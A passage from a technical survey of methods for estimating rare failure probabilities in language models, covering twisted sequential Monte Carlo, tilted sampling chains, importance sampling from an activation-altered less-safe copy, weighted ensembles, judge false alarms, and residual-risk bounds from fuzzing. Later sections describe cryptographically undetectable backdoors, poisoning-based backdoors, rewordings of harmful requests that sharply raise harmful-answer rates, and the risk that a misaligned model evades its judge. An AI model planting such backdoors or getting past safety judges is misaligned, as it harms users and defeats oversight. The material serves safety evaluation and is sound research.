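4. Repeat until the answers are complete. At the last token, use the actual result, 1 or 0, in place of ψ.

The estimate of p is the product of the average weights from all steps, with ψ set to 1 before the first token. If ψ were exactly right and Q were the ideal rule above, the first weight would equal p and the others would equal 1, so one answer would be enough to find p. A poor twist function makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as ψ and Q are never zero for a partial answer that can still fail. But if the twist function rates an opening far too low, the search will drop nearly all answers that begin that way.

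Zhao and colleagues train the twist function ψ by contrastive twist learning, which raises ψ for partial answers taken from failing responses and lowers it for those that the current function weights too heavily. This training needs failing responses, which the tester lacks at the start, so it has to begin with approximate ones.

They also derived a check on the result. The logarithm of the estimate is too low on average. If the tester inserts one exact draw from the failures into the population, the logarithm becomes too high on average, so the two calculations bracket the true value on average. A large gap between them can reveal a missed failure region. Suppose there are two equally probable regions and the twist function has learned only one. The inserted answer has an even chance of coming from the other region. If it does, its weight will be very large and the two calculations will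 be far apart. Getting an exact draw by ordinary sampling takes 1/p answers on average, which limits the check to failures that are not too rare.

### Tilting the distribution and rewriting endings

Dorman and colleagues use the score of the complete answer and don't estimate any values along the way. They tilt the model's distribution towards high scores:

P_λ(x) = P(x) e^(λS(x)) / Z(λ)

Here S(x) is the score, λ sets the strength of the tilt, and Z(λ) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At λ = 0, the distribution is the same as the original model's.

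To follow this distribution, their chain has the original model rewrite each answer from a random token onwards. For answers of equal length, the Metropolis–Hastings ratio is

[P(new) e^(λS(new)) / (P(old) e^(λS(old)))] × [P(old ending) / P(new ending)] = e^(λ(S(new) − S(old)))

where the probability of each ending is conditional on the shared opening. The model's probabilities cancel. With λ = 2, the chain accepts an ending that lowers the score by 1 about 14% of the time. The tester needs only the model's completions and their scores, so the method can also work on a model whose weights and token probabilities are secret.

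A strong tilt produces extreme answers but few ordinary ones, so Dorman and colleagues combine several tilts. If a share α_j of all samples comes from tilt λ_j, each sample gets the weight

w(x) = 1 / Σ_j α_j e^(λ_j S(x)) / Z(λ_j)

and p is the sum of the weights of the failing samples divided by the total number of samples. The constants Z(λ_j) are unknown, but each is an average under the original model and can be estimated with the same weights. This gives one equation per tilt, which a computer solves together. Chemists developed the technique to combine simulations run under different conditions.

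For example, suppose the score follows a standard normal distribution, and half the samples are untilted while half have λ = 3. Z(3) is then about 90. A sample with a score of 0 has a weight of about 2, and one with a score of 4 has a weight of about 0.001. No weight can exceed 2, because half the samples come from the original model. Samples from neighbouring tilts must also overlap, or the equations cannot link them.

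### Unreadable children's stories

Dorman and colleagues tested this on TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on simple children's stories. The prompt was the start of a story about a rhinoceros, and each completion had 100 tokens. One of their two scores was the automated readability index, which estimates the age needed to understand a text:

4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43

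A value of 14 corresponds to a university student, so a high value is a kind of failure for this model. The other score was the log-probability of the completion.

For each score, they generated 4.2 million ordinary completions. They compared these with about eight million steps of the tilted chains, which used a similar number of tokens because each step rewrites only half the completion on average. Half the chains searched for high scores and half for low ones, through ten tilts of increasing strength. The tilted chains filled many of the most extreme score ranges, which ordinary sampling had left empty, and gave estimates for scores orders of magnitude rarer.

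When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of the chains, some estimates for extreme scores changed by almost their full value. They conclude that these estimates are probably right to within an order of magnitude. The changes were sometimes as large as the margins of error, so those margins do not fully account for the error from chains that are too short. Longer chains would reduce this error, but more chains of the same length would not. There is also no independent check on the estimates for the rarest outputs, because ordinary sampling found no such outputs.

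Many of the least readable completions were nonsense, such as a story about a friend whose name repeats the syllable "ru" dozens of times. A very long word raises the number of characters per word, so the text gets a high score without being difficult in the ordinary sense. The model also gave such text a high probability, although nobody would write it. The search found a real quirk of the model, but a tester looking for difficult prose would need a different score.

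The chains often got stuck in this repetitive text. A random cut changes the first of 100 tokens in only 1% of steps. When it does, nearly the whole completion is new and usually has an ordinary score, so a strongly tilted chain rejects it. Each chain therefore tends to keep the same opening, and may find only one kind of failure if failures have several different openings. Dorman and colleagues discarded tilts for which their chains gave different results, but chains can also give similar results because they all missed the same region. They suggest letting chains with different tilts swap completions, so that a stuck chain can receive a new one.

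Tilting also needs a score with many possible values. For harmful text, Dorman and colleagues suggest replacing a yes-or-no judgement with something like a count of suspicious words.

### Sampling from an altered copy

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling with a less safe copy of the model as the proposal. They make the copy by adjusting the model's activations so that it gives harmful answers more often. They give each answer from the copy the usual weight, P(x)/Q(x).

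The weights vary more as the copy differs more from the original model. Angell and colleagues limit this by mixing some of the original model's probabilities into every token choice and by switching to the original model after a set number of tokens. If the original supplies half of each mixture, no token can contribute a factor above 2 to the weight. Over 100 tokens, the limit on the weight is still 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, which is too high to be useful. Switching to the original after ten tokens lowers the limit to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, because each remaining token contributes a factor of exactly 1.

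The method samples trial answers under random settings for a tenth of the prompts, then uses the cross-entropy update to pick one setting for all the prompts. The update needs no rising levels because the altered copies already produce enough harmful answers.

Besides Llama-3.1-8B, they put the 313 harmful requests to four other models, again taking 10,000 ordinary samples for each request.

| Model | Requests answered harmfully, most likely tokens only | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
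|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Each figure includes any answers the judge wrongly counted as harmful. The number of samples affects which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 samples per request, and to more requests after that.

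The importance-sampling estimates generally agreed with these reference values while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues say that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000, whereas naive Monte Carlo with 500 samples would return zero about 95% of the time. They found similar savings for two other kinds of failure, flattering the user and making up facts, with larger savings where failures were rarer.

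The comparison covers only requests for which ordinary sampling found a failure. This excludes 26% of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B and 82% for Olmo-3-7B, where an efficient method would be most useful. The reference values for the rarest remaining cases are also too high on average. If a request has a true failure probability of one in 100,000, 10,000 samples will usually contain no failure, and the comparison excludes the request. If they contain one, the reference value is one in 10,000, which is ten times too high. The evidence for the method is therefore good at probabilities well above one in 10,000 and weak below that.

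A copy altered in one way may also produce mainly one type of failure. For example, the original model may sometimes refuse at first and then give the harmful information anyway, while the copy mostly complies from the first word. The estimate will then leave out most of the failures that begin with a refusal. The agreement with ordinary sampling suggests that this was not a large problem for the requests that could be checked.

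Even an exact estimate for one prompt can be a poor guide to similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. For the most harmful rewording, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19% for one request to Phi-4, and from zero to 14% for one request to Qwen2.5-7B. Angell and colleagues combine such estimates to predict the worst result on unseen prompts, using extreme value theory as Jones and colleagues did.

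### Copying promising answers without changing the model

Liu and colleagues, in their October 2026 paper, adapt a method called the weighted ensemble, which Huber and Kim introduced in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind. Every token comes from the original model. The method changes only how many samples continue from each partial answer:

1. Start N empty answers, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Have the model extend each one by a fixed number of tokens.
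3. Sort the partial answers into bins, so that those in one bin have similar prospects of failing.
4. Give each occupied bin about the same number of places. Fill each place with a copy of a partial answer from that bin, chosen with probability proportional to its weight.
5. Divide the bin's total weight equally among its places.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the answers are complete, skipping the copying after the last extension. The estimate is the total weight of the answers that fail.

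Suppose eight partial answers each have a weight of 1/8. Seven look harmless and go into bin A, and one looks risky and goes into bin B. Each bin gets four places.

| Bin | Answers before | Total weight | Answers after | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7/8 | 4 | 7/32 |
| B | 1 | 1/8 | 4 | 1/32 |

The model now continues the risky opening four times instead of once. If one of those four answers fails and no others do, the estimate is 1/32, or about 3%. Naive Monte Carlo with eight answers can return only multiples of 1/8.

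### Why any set of bins gives an unbiased estimate

Copying does not change the expected failure probability. In the example, suppose the risky partial answer has a 20% chance of ending in failure, one answer in bin A has an 8% chance, and the others have none. Before the copying, the weighted total is

1/8 × 0.2 + 1/8 × 0.08 = 0.035

Afterwards, bin B contributes 4 × 1/32 × 0.2 = 0.025. In bin A, the answer with the 8% chance fills each of the four places with probability 1/7, so the expected contribution is 4 × 1/7 × 7/32 × 0.08 = 0.01. The total is still 0.035.

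The same calculation works for any bin. If a bin has total weight W and n places, and its partial answers have weights wᵢ and values vᵢ, its expected contribution after copying is

n × (W/n) × Σ (wᵢ/W) vᵢ = Σ wᵢvᵢ

Both W and n cancel. Extending the answers does not change the expected total either, because the value of a partial answer is the average of its values one step later. The total starts at p, so its expected value is p at every later step, including the last, when the total is the estimate. The bins can be random, badly chosen or different at each step, as long as every occupied bin keeps at least one place and the choices depend only on the search so far.

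Bad bins still make the estimate less precise. In the example, the chance that none of the four places in bin A goes to the answer with the 8% chance is (6/7)⁴, or 54%. The search then loses that branch of the tree for the rest of the run. The average stays right because, when a copy survives, it counts for 7/32 instead of 1/8. The variance that copying adds for each bin is

W²V/n

where V is the weighted variance of the values within the bin. If all the partial answers in a bin had the same chance of failing, V would be zero and it wouldn't matter which ones the search copied.

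Unlike ordinary splitting, the weighted ensemble keeps some answers from every occupied bin, so it can retain answers from a failure region even when their early scores are low. This helps only if the bins separate that region from the harmless answers around it.

The score is often a poor basis for early bins, because the first few words of an answer may give no sign of later harm. Liu and colleagues therefore first group partial answers by the model's internal activations, which can carry information about how the answer will continue, and switch to the score later.

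### A test on toxic stories

Liu and colleagues had a small TinyStories model continue a story about a girl who finds a mysterious cabinet, and used a classifier to score how toxic each continuation was. Only 13 of 1,048,576 ordinary samples were failures, which gives a reference failure probability of 1.24 in 100,000 with a relative error of about 28%.

Each method then had a budget of 14,336 samples per run, and the results cover 40 runs with different random seeds. The table gives the estimates in units of one in 100,000. The gain is the number of naive Monte Carlo samples needed for the same precision, divided by the number the method used. The first row and the gains for twisted sequential Monte Carlo and the altered copy come from the formula the paper uses for its other gains.

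| Method | Mean estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs that returned zero | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Monte Carlo, calculated | 1.24 | 2.94 | 84% | 1 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% | 0.47 |
| Altered copy | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% | 0.62 |
| Weighted ensemble, random bins | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Weighted ensemble, score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
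| Weighted ensemble, hybrid 1 | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Weighted ensemble, hybrid 2 | 1.25 | 2.07 | 5.9% | 2.02 |
| Weighted ensemble, hybrid 3 | 1.19 | 2.93 | 8.8% | 1.01 |

The means for the three hybrids, which used different internal activations, differed from the reference by 1.0% to 4.3%, while the mean for score-only bins was 49.7% too high. This difference could easily be chance, although Liu and colleagues treat it as evidence for the hybrid. The mean of 40 runs has a standard error of about 25% of the reference value even for the best hybrid, and about 61% for score-only bins. Since any set of bins gives an unbiased estimate, the 49.7% must come from chance and from error in the reference value.

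The spread between runs is a better basis for comparison, and it was larger than the estimate for every method. By this measure, the hybrids were one to two times as efficient as naive Monte Carlo, and all the other methods were less efficient than it. These gains are uncertain because a few large estimates can determine the spread over 40 runs.

The weighted ensemble did much better at finding failures. The best hybrid found at least one in about 97% of runs. Naive Monte Carlo would need about 285,000 samples for the same chance, 20 times as many as the hybrid. A run can find hundreds of failures and still give an imprecise estimate, because many of them can descend from the same few partial answers and so are not independent. The hybrids' reported effective sample sizes were around 750, which would mean an error of about 4% for independent samples, yet their estimates varied by more than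 150% from run to run. Random bins had the highest effective sample size, about 4,100, although nine in ten of their runs returned zero.

### A test on harmful requests

The second test used larger models and harmful requests from StrongREJECT, which Angell and colleagues also used. Each method had five runs of 1,024 samples. The table shows how far the mean estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was from a reference value based on 10,000 ordinary samples. The last column shows the typical error of naive Monte Carlo with the same total number of samples.

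| Type of request | Failure probability | Weighted ensemble, hybrid | Weighted ensemble, score only | Altered copy | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Naive Monte Carlo, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 14% | 32% | 31% | 54% | 9% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 16% | 46% | 44% | 79% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 26% | 61% | 129% | 100% | 28% |

The hybrid had the smallest error of the four tested methods, but two of the three probabilities were above 1%, where naive Monte Carlo works well. Naive Monte Carlo would typically have been more accurate than the hybrid in those two cases and about as accurate in the third.

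The comparison may also understate how well the altered copy can work. Only 2.3% of its answers to the disinformation request were failures, compared with 2.6% for the unaltered model. A copy that doesn't fail more often than the original has no use as a proposal, so its settings were probably poor in this test. Liu and colleagues report that the weighted ensemble took less running time, since it doesn't require learning a proposal.

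### Reusing samples when the definition of failure widens

Developers often revise what they count as harmful. Liu and colleagues tested whether samples from an earlier search remain useful when this happens. They ran each method on toxic stories with a threshold of 5, then lowered the threshold to 3 and recalculated the probability from the same samples. The reference probability rose from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. The weighted ensemble's estimates differed from the new value by about 1% to 14%, while those from twisted sequential Monte Carlo and the altered copy were about 60% too low.

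A good proposal concentrates on failures under the old definition. The ideal one produces nothing else, so its samples contain no information about failures that the new definition adds. A practical proposal, such as one that sometimes samples from the original model, can still produce the new failures, but perhaps too rarely for most runs to include any.

The weighted ensemble's advantage in this test also depends on how the definition changed. Lowering the threshold adds near-misses, many of which the search had already collected. If the developer adds an unrelated kind of harm, the search will not have been directed towards it. The estimate will still be unbiased, but it may be no more precise than one from ordinary sampling. A tester who can run a new search could also fit a new proposal.

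### Changing the model or reallocating its samples

Reallocation helps more when a failure becomes likely in stages than when it depends on a single token. If a one-in-a-million failure requires six choices, each with a probability of 10%, a search can copy the best partial answers after each choice, as in splitting with six levels. If the failure instead depends on one token with a probability of one in a million, nothing earlier in the answer shows which partial answers to copy. A weighted ensemble with 14,336 partial answers would have only a 1.4% chance of drawing that token.

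An altered model can avoid this problem. If it raises the probability of the token from one in a million to 1%, drawing it will take about 100 samples on average. But the alteration has to raise the probability of the right token, and a tester who does not know the failure can't be sure that it does. An altered model may even make some failures rarer, and importance sampling will then usually underestimate their probability.

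Twisted sequential Monte Carlo combines the two approaches by changing the token probabilities and copying promising partial answers. Both parts depend on the twist function, so an opening that gets too low a score can become rarer in the proposal and also lose its copies.

The choice also depends on access to the model. Angell and colleagues' method needs the model's weights, and so does any method that groups partial answers by internal activations. Someone testing a commercial model from outside can use the weighted ensemble with score-only bins or Dorman and colleagues' tilted chains, if the provider lets users continue a partial answer. But in the toxic-story test, score-only bins were less efficient than naive Monte Carlo.

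## What a found failure and an empty search each prove

A failing output proves that the system can fail, provided the judge is right. A simulated crash is usually easy to confirm by rerunning the same inputs. Failures in text are harder to confirm, and the rarer real failures are, the more likely it is that a flagged output was flagged by mistake.

Suppose a language model fails once in a million outputs. Its judge recognises every real failure and wrongly flags one safe output in 10,000. Out of a million outputs, the judge flags one real failure and about 100 safe outputs, so only about 1% of the flagged outputs are real. In general, if the judge recognises a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of safe outputs, the share of flagged outputs that are real is

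sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

The same mistakes distort the estimated failure probability. Every method that relies on this judge estimates the probability that an output is flagged, which is 101 in a million, when the true failure probability is one in a million. Drawing more samples makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges' mistakes may cause errors in their estimates. They sampled 10,000 responses to each request, so a judge that wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000 would flag at least one response to 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, they found at least one flagged response to only 17.9% of requests. If false alarms were equally likely on every request, their rate on Olmo's responses was at most about 2 in 100,000. Even a judge that accurate could produce nearly all of Olmo's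 flagged requests through false alarms. The only way to find out how many flagged responses were actually harmful is to check them.

Some importance-sampling estimates are far smaller. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 5 in a trillion. To measure this across all of the model's ordinary responses, a judge would have to wrongly flag fewer than five in a trillion, and confirming that would take hundreds of billions of labelled responses.

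### How a search collects the judge's mistakes

An ideal importance sampler draws from the original distribution restricted to flagged outputs, so 1% of them would still be real failures. A search that keeps raising the score past the threshold can make that share smaller. Suppose the threshold is 0.75, and the judge gives real failures a score of 0.8 and outputs it wrongly flags a score of 1. A search that tilts the distribution by e^(λS), with λ = 10, makes each wrongly flagged output 7.4 times as probable relative to a real failure. Only about one flagged output in 740 is then a real failure.

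If the judge gave real failures the higher scores, the same tilt would raise their share to about 7%. But a search tends to favour the judge's mistakes, because it keeps the highest-scoring of many candidates, including any that score high only by error. It may also produce odd text of a kind nobody tested the judge on, such as the repeated syllables in Dorman and colleagues' children's stories. The judge's error rate on ordinary text is then a poor guide to its error rate on the search results.

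### What re-checking can repair

Subtracting the judge's false-alarm rate from the estimate is not practical here. To measure a rate of one in 10,000 to within one in a million, people would have to label about 100 million safe outputs. Even then, the remaining error would be as large as the true failure probability.

Checking only the flagged outputs takes far less work. If 1% of them are real failures, reading about 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. Estimating the share of real failures with a relative error of 10% takes about 9,900 readings. Multiplying the original estimate by that share corrects it for false alarms. If the samples have importance weights, the checkers should pick flagged outputs with probability proportional to weight. Otherwise they measure the share of real failures under the proposal instead of under the original model.

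A second judge can reduce the number of outputs that people have to read. If it rejects 99% of the first judge's false alarms and keeps every real failure, the 101 flagged outputs fall to about two, one of them real. Estimating the share of real failures with a 10% error then takes only about 100 readings. But two judges trained on similar examples may make the same mistakes. If the second judge rejects only half of the false alarms, about 50 remain, and real failures are still only 2% of the flagged outputs.

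The second check can also test a different property from the first. When Angell and colleagues measured flattery and made-up facts, they had a language model score each response from 0 to 100 for both the unwanted trait and coherence. They counted a failure only if both scores were at least 50. This filters out nonsense that scores high on the trait, but not coherent text that the scoring model misreads.

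None of these checks can recover failures that the first judge missed. If that judge scores a kind of failure as safe, the search moves away from those outputs and nobody reads them. Angell and colleagues warn that a capable enough misaligned system could behave harmfully without being detected. To look for such misses, people have to read some outputs that the judge did not flag.

### No failures in n independent samples

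If n independent draws from the original distribution contain no failure, the failure probability is probably low. The chance of such a result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the failure rate p were above 3/n, n random draws would contain no failures less than 5% of the time. After 10,000 draws without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes three million draws without a failure. If the judge recognises only half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6/n.

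Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as a sampling problem, mentions an older estimate, Laplace's rule of succession. After n tests without a failure, the rule puts the probability that the next test finds one at 1/(n + 2). For 10,000 tests, that is about one in 10,000, or a third of the 95% limit. The estimate is lower because it is an average, not an upper limit. It assumes that every failure rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely before testing.

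### Why the limit does not carry over to adaptive samples

In an adaptive search, each sample's chance of failing depends on the samples before it. Write q_k for the chance that sample k fails if none of the earlier samples did. The chance of an empty search is then

(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − q_n)

When draws are independent, every q_k equals p, which gives the limit of 3/n. In an adaptive search, q_k may be much higher than p or almost zero, depending on whether the search has moved towards a failure region or away from it.

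For example, suppose the failure region fills one ten-thousandth of the space, and SRC misses it with its first 1,000 random points and contracts around a harmless peak, as in the two-peak example. If SRC then draws another 99,000 points around that peak, applying the formula 3/n to all 100,000 points would put the failure rate below 3 in 100,000, but the true rate is 10 in 100,000. Only the first 1,000 points came from the whole space, and they support a limit of 3 in 1,000.

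A search can keep a valid limit by drawing a fixed share c of its samples from the original distribution throughout. Every q_k is then at least cp, so an empty search gives a limit of 3/(cn). If half the samples come from the original distribution, the limit is 6/n. The other half may find a failure much sooner, but they do not lower the limit if they find none.

The same argument works for importance sampling if no weight can exceed W. The proposal then produces failures with probability at least p/W, so an empty search of n samples puts an upper limit of 3W/n on p. For the altered language model whose importance weights could not exceed 1,024, a search of 500 samples that found no failure gives a limit of about 6, which rules out nothing because no probability can exceed 1.

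Since c is at most 1 and W is at least 1, neither limit can be lower than the 3/n limit from plain sampling. An empty adaptive search can support a stronger claim than plain sampling only if we also assume something about where failures lie or how the score behaves near them.

### Residual risk in software fuzzing

Software testers face the same problem in fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find bugs. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, define residual risk as the probability that the next input triggers a bug not yet found. They bound it by the probability that the next input reaches new code, which testers can estimate from the inputs already run.

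The standard method, the Good–Turing estimator, counts the parts of the program that exactly one input has reached and divides by the number of inputs. If a million random inputs have run and 20 parts were each reached by only one of them, the next input should reach about 0.00002 new parts on average. This works because any of the million inputs could have come last, and the last input reached a new part only if no other input reached it.

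The Good–Turing estimate can greatly overestimate the risk because parts of a program often run together. In an example from Lee and Böhme, the 100th input enters a rarely visited branch, and the number of parts reached only once jumps from 4 to 1,021. The estimate rises from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one such part. Three of the 100 inputs did, so their estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, the median error of their estimates was a fifth of the Good–Turing estimator's.

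Both estimates assume that an input that triggers a new bug also reaches something the tester counts as new. But a bug in code that has already run thousands of times may appear only with one particular value, and counting the code reached would not reveal it.

The Good–Turing estimator also assumes independent inputs, but most modern fuzzers are adaptive. These greybox fuzzers keep each input that reaches new code and make small changes to it to try to reach more. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators for independent inputs systematically and substantially underestimate the risk left after such a campaign. Reaching the allowed risk might take a campaign orders of magnitude longer than estimated.

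The cause is called adaptive bias. The chance of finding a particular error rises as the fuzzer collects better inputs to modify. Adaptive fuzzing can also lower the count used in the Good–Turing estimate, which is the number of pieces of code that only one input has reached. When an input reaches new code, variants of it soon reach the same code, so that code drops out of the count.

In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024) correct a related estimate, of how fast a campaign will reach new code if it continues. The distribution of inputs changes little within a short stretch of the campaign, so they shuffle the results from that stretch and treat them as independent. They repeat this for many stretches and extend the trend. For four of five programs, their predictions had at most a tenth of the error of an existing method that ignores adaptive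 bias. The trend cannot predict a sudden breakthrough, such as an input that unlocks a large unvisited part of the program.

Residual risk in adaptive fuzzing also differs from the failure rate users would see. It depends on the inputs the fuzzer would generate next, so it can rise during a campaign while the users' failure rate stays the same. Residual risk is closer to the risk from an attacker. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes using an estimate of it for the chance that an attacker finds a vulnerability the tester missed. The estimate applies only if the attacker has no more resources than the tester and no better fuzzer.

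### A score that stays flat until the failure

A score-guided search is no better than blind guessing if the score stays flat until the search finds a failure. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its prompt contains one particular sequence of 20 lower-case letters, and a sequence with 19 correct letters has no effect. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible sequences. A search that tried a billion different sequences a second for a century would have about a one in six billion chance of finding the right one.

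A score based on the model's internal activations may help. If the model compares the prompt with the password one letter at a time, those activations may change as more letters match, and a search could follow that change. In some cryptographic constructions, however, even access to the model's internals does not help.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change an application slightly and get it approved. The model works normally on ordinary applications.

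Their first construction can add a backdoor to any model using a digital signature, a code that only the key's owner can produce but anyone can check. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid signature. Someone who can query both the original and the altered model still can't feasibly find an input on which they differ, and seeing some working backdoor inputs doesn't help them make new ones. This guarantee covers people who can only query the model, so inspecting its weights might still reveal the signature check.

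The second construction also hides the backdoor from someone who has the model's complete description and training data. The dishonest trainer follows the normal training procedure and changes only the random numbers it uses. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units. They leave open whether it works for other popular training methods, so the proof doesn't show that anyone can hide such a backdoor in a modern language model.

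Both results assume that the observer has limited computing power and that certain mathematical problems are hard. The first construction assumes that it is hard to forge a signature. The second assumes that it is hard to tell specially prepared random numbers from ordinary ones, a task at least as hard as certain problems that cryptographers widely believe are too hard to solve in practice. Nobody has proved these assumptions, but much of modern cryptography relies on similar ones.

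The 3/n limit still holds for a model with a backdoor. Backdoor inputs are so rare in ordinary use that a million random applications would almost certainly include none. The failure rate on ordinary applications is below 3 in a million, but an attacker with the key can cause a failure every time.

Some defences do not require finding the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the trainer used them. Adding random noise to each input can also disrupt a backdoor, but only if the client knows how large the attacker's changes can be. A little further training may not help, because the signature-based backdoor can survive it.

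Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can plant a backdoor only through the labels of the training examples can't make the rule separating triggers from ordinary inputs cryptographically hard to reconstruct. If the model can learn this rule from labelled examples, a defender with the same number of such examples can learn it by running the same training.

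Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance level when it was designed to be hard to learn. The proof doesn't help a defender whose search has found nothing, because the defender needs labelled examples of triggers. It also doesn't cover the methods of Goldwasser and colleagues, which use the weights or the random numbers instead of the labels.

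### Upper limits from the most likely failure

A tester who knows something about the shape of the failure region can get a lower limit than 3/n. Huang, Lam and Zhao (2018), in *Rare-Event Simulation Without Structural Information*, study systems whose inputs are independent bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They assume a single convex failure region, meaning one without dents. The most likely failure is then the point a* in the region closest to the centre, and every other failure x satisfies

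a* · (x − a*) ≥ 0

This means all failures lie beyond a flat boundary that passes through a* at right angles to the line from the centre. A point with this property is called a dominating point. The failure probability is at most the probability of landing beyond the boundary, which is the chance that a single bell-curve variable exceeds the distance from the centre to a*.

In one test, failures fill a disc of radius 2 centred on (5, 5). The disc's closest point is about 5.07 from the centre of the distribution, which gives an upper limit of 2 in 10 million on the probability of failure. The true probability is about half that. But the limit holds only if the search finds the exact closest point. If the closest failure found is 5.3 from the centre, the same calculation gives 0.6 in 10 million, which is below the true probability.

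Huang and colleagues use the point to build an importance sampling proposal rather than a limit. They spend half the budget on uniform samples over the range of possible inputs, pick the failure closest to the centre, and centre the proposal there. They prove that centring the proposal at distance d from the real a* can multiply the upper bound on the average squared weighted result, which determines the variance, by e^(d²). This factor is about 2.7 at a distance of 1 and about 8,100 at a distance of 3.

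The method, using 25,000 uniform samples and about 10,000 from the proposal distribution, was as precise as uniform sampling with 50,000. This test was easy for the first stage because failures fill about an eighth of the square it sampled. The method needs at least one failure among the uniform samples, and falls back on another procedure if there is none.

Each failure region needs its own dominating point, and the sum of the regions' upper limits is an upper limit on the total failure probability. If the search misses a point, the sum is no longer a valid limit. Suppose two regions lie in different directions from the centre, each containing everything beyond a flat boundary, with the boundaries at distances of 4 and 4.5. Their probabilities are about 32 and 3.4 in a million. Missing the farther region lowers the total by 10%, while missing the nearer one lowers it by 90%.

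A more cautious method counts every input as a failure unless the tests show it is safe. This requires an assumption about which other inputs are safe when a tested one is. Suppose a system has two standard normal inputs, and raising either one can never make a failing case safe. If the system is safe at (3, 3), it is also safe wherever both inputs are 3 or less. Counting everything else as a failure gives an upper limit of 0.27% on the probability of failure.

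This limit can't be too low if the assumption is true, but it can be far too high. If the system fails when the inputs add up to at least 6.5, the true probability is about 2.2 in a million, and the limit is about 1,250 times too high. Adding safe tests at (1, 5), (2, 4), (4, 2) and (5, 1) reduces it to 69 in a million, which is still 32 times too high. With more inputs, a similarly close limit needs many more tests. The assumption may also be false for a learned system, which can fail at a moderate speed and be safe at a higher one.

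### What to report

*Assurances in Software Testing* recommends that security certificates state the conditions under which their statistical guarantees hold. A useful report of a rare-failure search would include:

- **The distribution.** The report should specify the prompts or other inputs, any sampling settings, and whether the estimate describes ordinary use or an attack.
- **The score and threshold.** In one of the toxic-story tests of Liu and colleagues, lowering the threshold from 5 to 4.5 raised the reference probability from 4.4 to 6.6 in 100,000. Lowering it to 4 raised it to 12.2.
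- **The judge's errors.** Both false alarms and missed failures matter, preferably measured on outputs like those the search produced. The report should also give the number of flagged outputs that people checked and confirmed.
- **The budget.** This includes the samples used to train or tune the method. The number drawn independently from the original distribution should appear separately, because only those support the 3/n limit.
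- **The number of runs and their spread.** Each run should start from new random samples, and the report should include the runs that found nothing.

For example, suppose ten runs used a million samples in total and flagged no output. If 100,000 of those samples came independently from the original distribution, the rate of flagged outputs is below 3 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. If the judge recognises 80% of real failures, the upper limit on the rate of real failures is 3.75 in 100,000. This second limit also assumes that the judge is equally good at recognising kinds of failure nobody has seen yet.
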